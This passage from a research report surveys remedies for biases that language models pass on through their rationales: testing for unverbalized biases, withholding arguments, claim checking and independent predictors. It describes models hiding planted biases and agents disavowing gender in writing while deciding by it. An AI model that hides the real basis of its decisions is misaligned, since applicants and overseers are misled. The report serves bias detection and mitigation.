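Reading a rationale closely rarely reveals the cue behind it, so most remedies rely on other methods. A developer can test the source model for biases, change what it passes on, change how the receiving model uses it, or let another system influence the result. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on similar problems, such as ordinary mistakes or false notes from a software tool.

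### Testing the source for biases

The procedure that Arcuschin and colleagues used to find unverbalized biases needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It works on a collection of inputs for one task, such as loan applications:

1. **Propose concepts.** Software sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and suggests concepts that might affect a decision. It never sees the tested model's answers.
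2. **Write paired inputs.** For each concept, o3 writes one instruction for making it more prominent and one for removing it. A cheaper model applies both to each input, and a third model rejects concepts whose pairs differ in other ways.
3. **Drop concepts that the model discusses openly.** The tested model answers the original inputs. If more than 30% of its responses cite a concept as a justification, the procedure drops that concept.
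4. **Compare decisions.** The tested model decides on both versions of each input, and McNemar's test measures whether the differences favour one version.
5. **Check the reasoning.** Another model reads the responses to the discordant pairs. If more than 30% cite the concept, it doesn't count as unverbalized.
6. **Stop early where possible.** Steps 4 and 5 start with 20 inputs per group and double the number at each stage, until the result is clear or the inputs run out.

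Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in whether the applicant speaks Spanish (the figures are invented). The two decisions agree for 900 pairs. In 68 of the other 100, the model accepts only the version with Spanish, and in 32 only the version without. If Spanish made no difference, the split should be close to 50–50. McNemar's statistic is

(68 − 32)² / (68 + 32) = 12.96

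Chance would produce a value this large about three times in 10,000. The net effect is 36 acceptances in 1,000, or 3.6 percentage points.

With 50 concepts and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three false findings. The procedure therefore divides the threshold by the number of concepts, which gives 0.1% here. The Spanish result still passes, but a split of 60 to 40 would fail because its probability is about 4.6%.

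Testing the same concept at several stages raises the risk of a false positive, so the early thresholds are much stricter. In this example, a concept could pass halfway through the inputs only if the probability of its result arising by chance was below about three in a million. The procedure also stops testing a concept once it has at least 25 discordant pairs and less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Early stopping cut the cost by about a third.

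Arcuschin and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases across the seven models, averaging 3.4 points. Some are the same bias measured in different ways. For example, six of the hiring concepts were versions of gender, which the rewriting changed through pronouns, first names or an explicit label.

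Several findings were new. QwQ-32B accepted Spanish speakers 4 points more often for a job that didn't require Spanish. Three Google models favoured loan applicants with better English by 2 to 5 points, and two of them also favoured formally worded applications.

A third of the 52 confidence intervals include zero, but the intervals are too wide because the Agresti–Caffo method used to compute them is meant for independent samples and ignores the pairing. A better check was to plant biases in Gemma 3 27B and instruct it either to hide them or to state them openly. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

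The study cost about $5,000, or $97 per bias. Its main limit is that it can find only concepts that someone or something proposes. If a professor's opinion appeared in 1% of a company's prompts, a random sample of 30 would include such a prompt only about a quarter of the time. People can add their own suggestions, but only for concepts they already have in mind.

The procedure also measures a tendency across many decisions, so it can't identify which rationales a bias has affected. A developer who finds a bias can remove the cue from the source's input, which should prevent the transfer. This is an inference, because Arcuschin and colleagues didn't pass the models' reasoning to a reader.

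### Passing the answer or the argument

If the source passes on only its answer, the reader can't be influenced by a slanted argument. But the reader can still copy the answer, and it loses the reasons that would help it check a wrong answer or understand a right one.

Passing the argument without the answer has a different weakness. The paragraph about specific heat supports B even if the letter is removed from the end. Hao and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o that had rejected an answer given alone sometimes accepted it once they could read the reasoning.

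In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model drafted an answer with its reasoning. A second model received the draft along with what it needed to answer independently, such as the relevant paragraphs or a description of a database. The drafts contained ordinary mistakes and no hidden cues.

Across five readers and five sets of questions, the reader could answer correctly from the evidence alone in 2,667 cases. With the draft, it got 297 of these (11%) wrong, and the error rate reached 32% for one combination of reader and question set. In 77 of the 82 such errors the researchers examined, the reader had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

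They also changed only the draft's final answer and one sentence that stated the conclusion. This significantly changed the reader's accuracy in four of nine combinations. The stated conclusion therefore has some influence of its own, and deleting it should remove that influence, but the supporting reasoning adds to it.

Deleting the argument as well can remove useful material, even when the answer is wrong. On one set of questions, Kimi K2.6 wrote 87 drafts with wrong answers. These drafts lowered the reader's accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions it could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. When a wrong draft helped, Kimi's reasoning usually contained the correct answer.

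A filter that removes bad messages can lower accuracy if it also removes too many good ones. On Gong and colleagues' database task, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points on average, while removing a correct one lowered it by about 21. A filter therefore breaks even only if about 66% of the drafts it removes are wrong, since 21/(21 + 10.9) ≈ 0.66. On a task with fewer wrong drafts, the break-even point was 94%. The word-frequency classifier described earlier would fall far short of both thresholds, since only about one in five of its flags is correct.

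### Passing the original material

A system can also leave out the source's reasoning and give the reader the material behind it. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) does this for tasks that involve document search. One model searches, the system stores the retrieved text separately, and a final call answers from that text. This separation is meant to stop reasoning errors from building up, but it should also keep slanted arguments from reaching the reader.

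However, the source still selects which passages to retrieve, so a source biased towards B might retrieve one about specific heat and none about heat conduction.

A more serious problem is that the original material may contain the cue. Suppose an applicant's name shifts the source's decisions by 4 points and would shift the reader's by the same amount if the reader saw it. Suppose also that, as in the earlier invented example, the reader picks up 85% of any shift in the source's rationales. The reader's decisions then shift by 3.4 points if it receives only the rationale and by 4 points if it receives the full application instead, so replacing the rationale with the original makes the bias slightly worse. Giving the reader the application without the name would avoid both shifts, provided nothing else in it reveals the same information.

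Real models may well share a bias in this way. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases in models from five companies, and all the gender biases favoured women, while all the race and ethnicity biases favoured the minority group. A second model that saw the name would probably favour the same group as the first.

Telling the model that reads an explanation to ignore the name may not help much, because a model can reject a bias in writing and still make a biased decision. In one experiment, *Corrupting Ties* (2026) gave one agent a gender bias and passed its decision and justification to a second agent, which made the final decision. In 57 cases where the final decision changed in the direction of the bias, the second agent often explicitly rejected gender as a reason and still reversed its decision. The researchers selected these cases because the decision had changed, so they can't show how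 often this happens.

Deleting a name usually removes little useful information, but some cues are harder to separate from legitimate evidence. A follow-up test suggested that QwQ-32B preferred Spanish speakers partly because of ethnicity or culture, not only because they spoke several languages. Deleting names would still leave the mention of Spanish, and deleting language skills as well could hide a real qualification.

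The professor's remark is easier to handle because the reader needs only the question and its options, so the system can leave the remark out. If the system forwards the full prompt, the remark may sway the reader directly, but the reader could also see why the source might have chosen B and would have a chance to discount the remark.

### Answering before reading

The reader can also answer the question before it sees the rationale, which takes two separate calls to the model. A prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) includes the instruction to rederive the key steps "BEFORE reading peers", but the same prompt contains the peers' responses. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so those responses can influence its answer from the start.

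Gong and colleagues used separate steps, in which the reader answered from its own evidence, then saw the draft and answered again. On four sets of questions, this kept the benefit of correct drafts but didn't protect the reader from wrong ones. An instruction to put the evidence first didn't help either.

An independent answer is more useful if the reader can't revise it. A system could store the first answer, compare it with the source's, and send disagreements to a person. The rationale then couldn't change the stored answer, though a cue in the reader's own material still could. When Gong and colleagues' readers had good evidence, the drafts changed their overall accuracy by only −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3). Readers with such evidence would therefore lose little accuracy on average by ignoring the drafts, but readers without it would lose a lot.

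Prompts that tell a model to hold firm usually make it reject good advice too. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six remedies for conformity on 23 open-weight models, which faced scripted peers that all gave the same answer. With the strongest of the previously published prompts, the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept against wrong peers rose by 7.9 points, but the share of corrections they accepted from peers that were right fell by 15.3 points.

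Reasoning before answering was the only remedy that improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and it did so only on MMLU. On harder science questions and obscure facts, it had the same trade-off as the other remedies. Hussain and Nielbo argue that reasoning adds useful information only when the model can reliably work out the answer. Reasoning might therefore help with the spoons, but a hiring decision rarely has an answer that anyone can work out.

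### Checking each claim

Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) is a method for reducing false statements in a model's draft. The model plans questions that would test the draft, answers them independently of it, and then revises the draft (Liu and Gao, *Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

Liu and Gao applied the same principle to claims from a tool. They asked models to decide whether C or C++ functions contained a security vulnerability, and supplied notes from a program that analyses code. The most harmful false notes reported a safety check that was missing from the code. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat disputed such notes in only 28% of its answers, though it could usually find the error when asked to check. In a separate call that asked it to compare each claim with the code, it refuted 76% of the false claims and only 2% of the true ones of the same type.

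The *verify-show* strategy makes this check routine. A first call marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the relevant code. A second call makes the decision using the remaining notes and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts.

In the final test on new functions, verify-show raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false notes from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). Its accuracy with true notes didn't change. For a second model, qwen-plus, accuracy with false notes rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Verify-show doubles the number of calls.

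The alternatives were weaker or less reliable. Showing the refuted claims had raised accuracy by 13 points during development, while silently removing them raised it by 6. Having the model decide before it saw the notes raised accuracy by 5 points. Rewording the notes as claims to verify gave the largest gain at first, from 64% to 82%, but on new functions accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. The first result probably overstated the effect, because Liu and Gao had chosen that wording for doing well on the first set.

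These notes were false, and a model could refute them by reading the code. Similarly, a verifier with a reliable physics text would catch the claim about specific heat in the spoon paragraph. But when the bias lies in which true facts the source mentions, as with the remark about an applicant being too senior, every claim can pass the check. Asking a reviewer to look for missing premises, as described earlier, also produced many false alarms.

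Checking claims also requires the original material, including any cue it contains, such as an applicant's name. In one untested solution, the verifier would see the full application but return only its verdicts on specific factual claims, and another model would make the decision without seeing the name.

### A different reader or a statistical predictor

On questions where the draft was wrong, Gong and colleagues found that removing the draft and replacing the reader gained 11 to 24 points more than removing the draft alone. Replacement readers from the same model family helped about as much as those from other families, although a reader from another developer might not share the source's weaknesses.

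Across eight models, the replacement's accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in recovery. Gong and colleagues attribute part of the rest to model diversity, though with so few models this could easily be noise. A developer should therefore prioritize the reader's accuracy over whether it comes from a different model family. A different family may not help at all if the reader sees the applicant's name, given how similar the models' biases were.

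A statistical predictor offers a more complete separation because it calculates from the data without using the rationale. Wu and colleagues used one in their longer pipeline, where a judge settled disagreements between it and the prediction agent. The predictor was *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the students it gives a 30% chance of failing should fail.

This is the closest test of a remedy for hidden transfer, because in some runs only the explanation agent had the secret instruction. The table shows the effect on Favor Bias Strength in the mathematics data, with women as the favoured group.

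| Model | Explanation and prediction agents only | With the predictor and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.228 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.145 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.031 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0.083 | 0.057 |

Wu and colleagues report that this arrangement reduced bias by 74% on average when the prediction agent itself had the instruction. When the bias came through the explanation, the average reduction was about 31%, and only Gemini-3's reduction was clearly larger than the margins of error.

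The judge may be the reason, since it reads the same biased explanation as the prediction agent. When that explanation leads the prediction agent to disagree with the predictor, the case goes to the judge. A developer could withhold the explanation from the judge, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

A predictor also needs many past cases with known outcomes. Schools have exam results, but no such record exists for most questions people ask a language model. In hiring, the record may consist of earlier decisions by biased people or models, and a predictor trained on those decisions could be well calibrated and still reproduce the bias.
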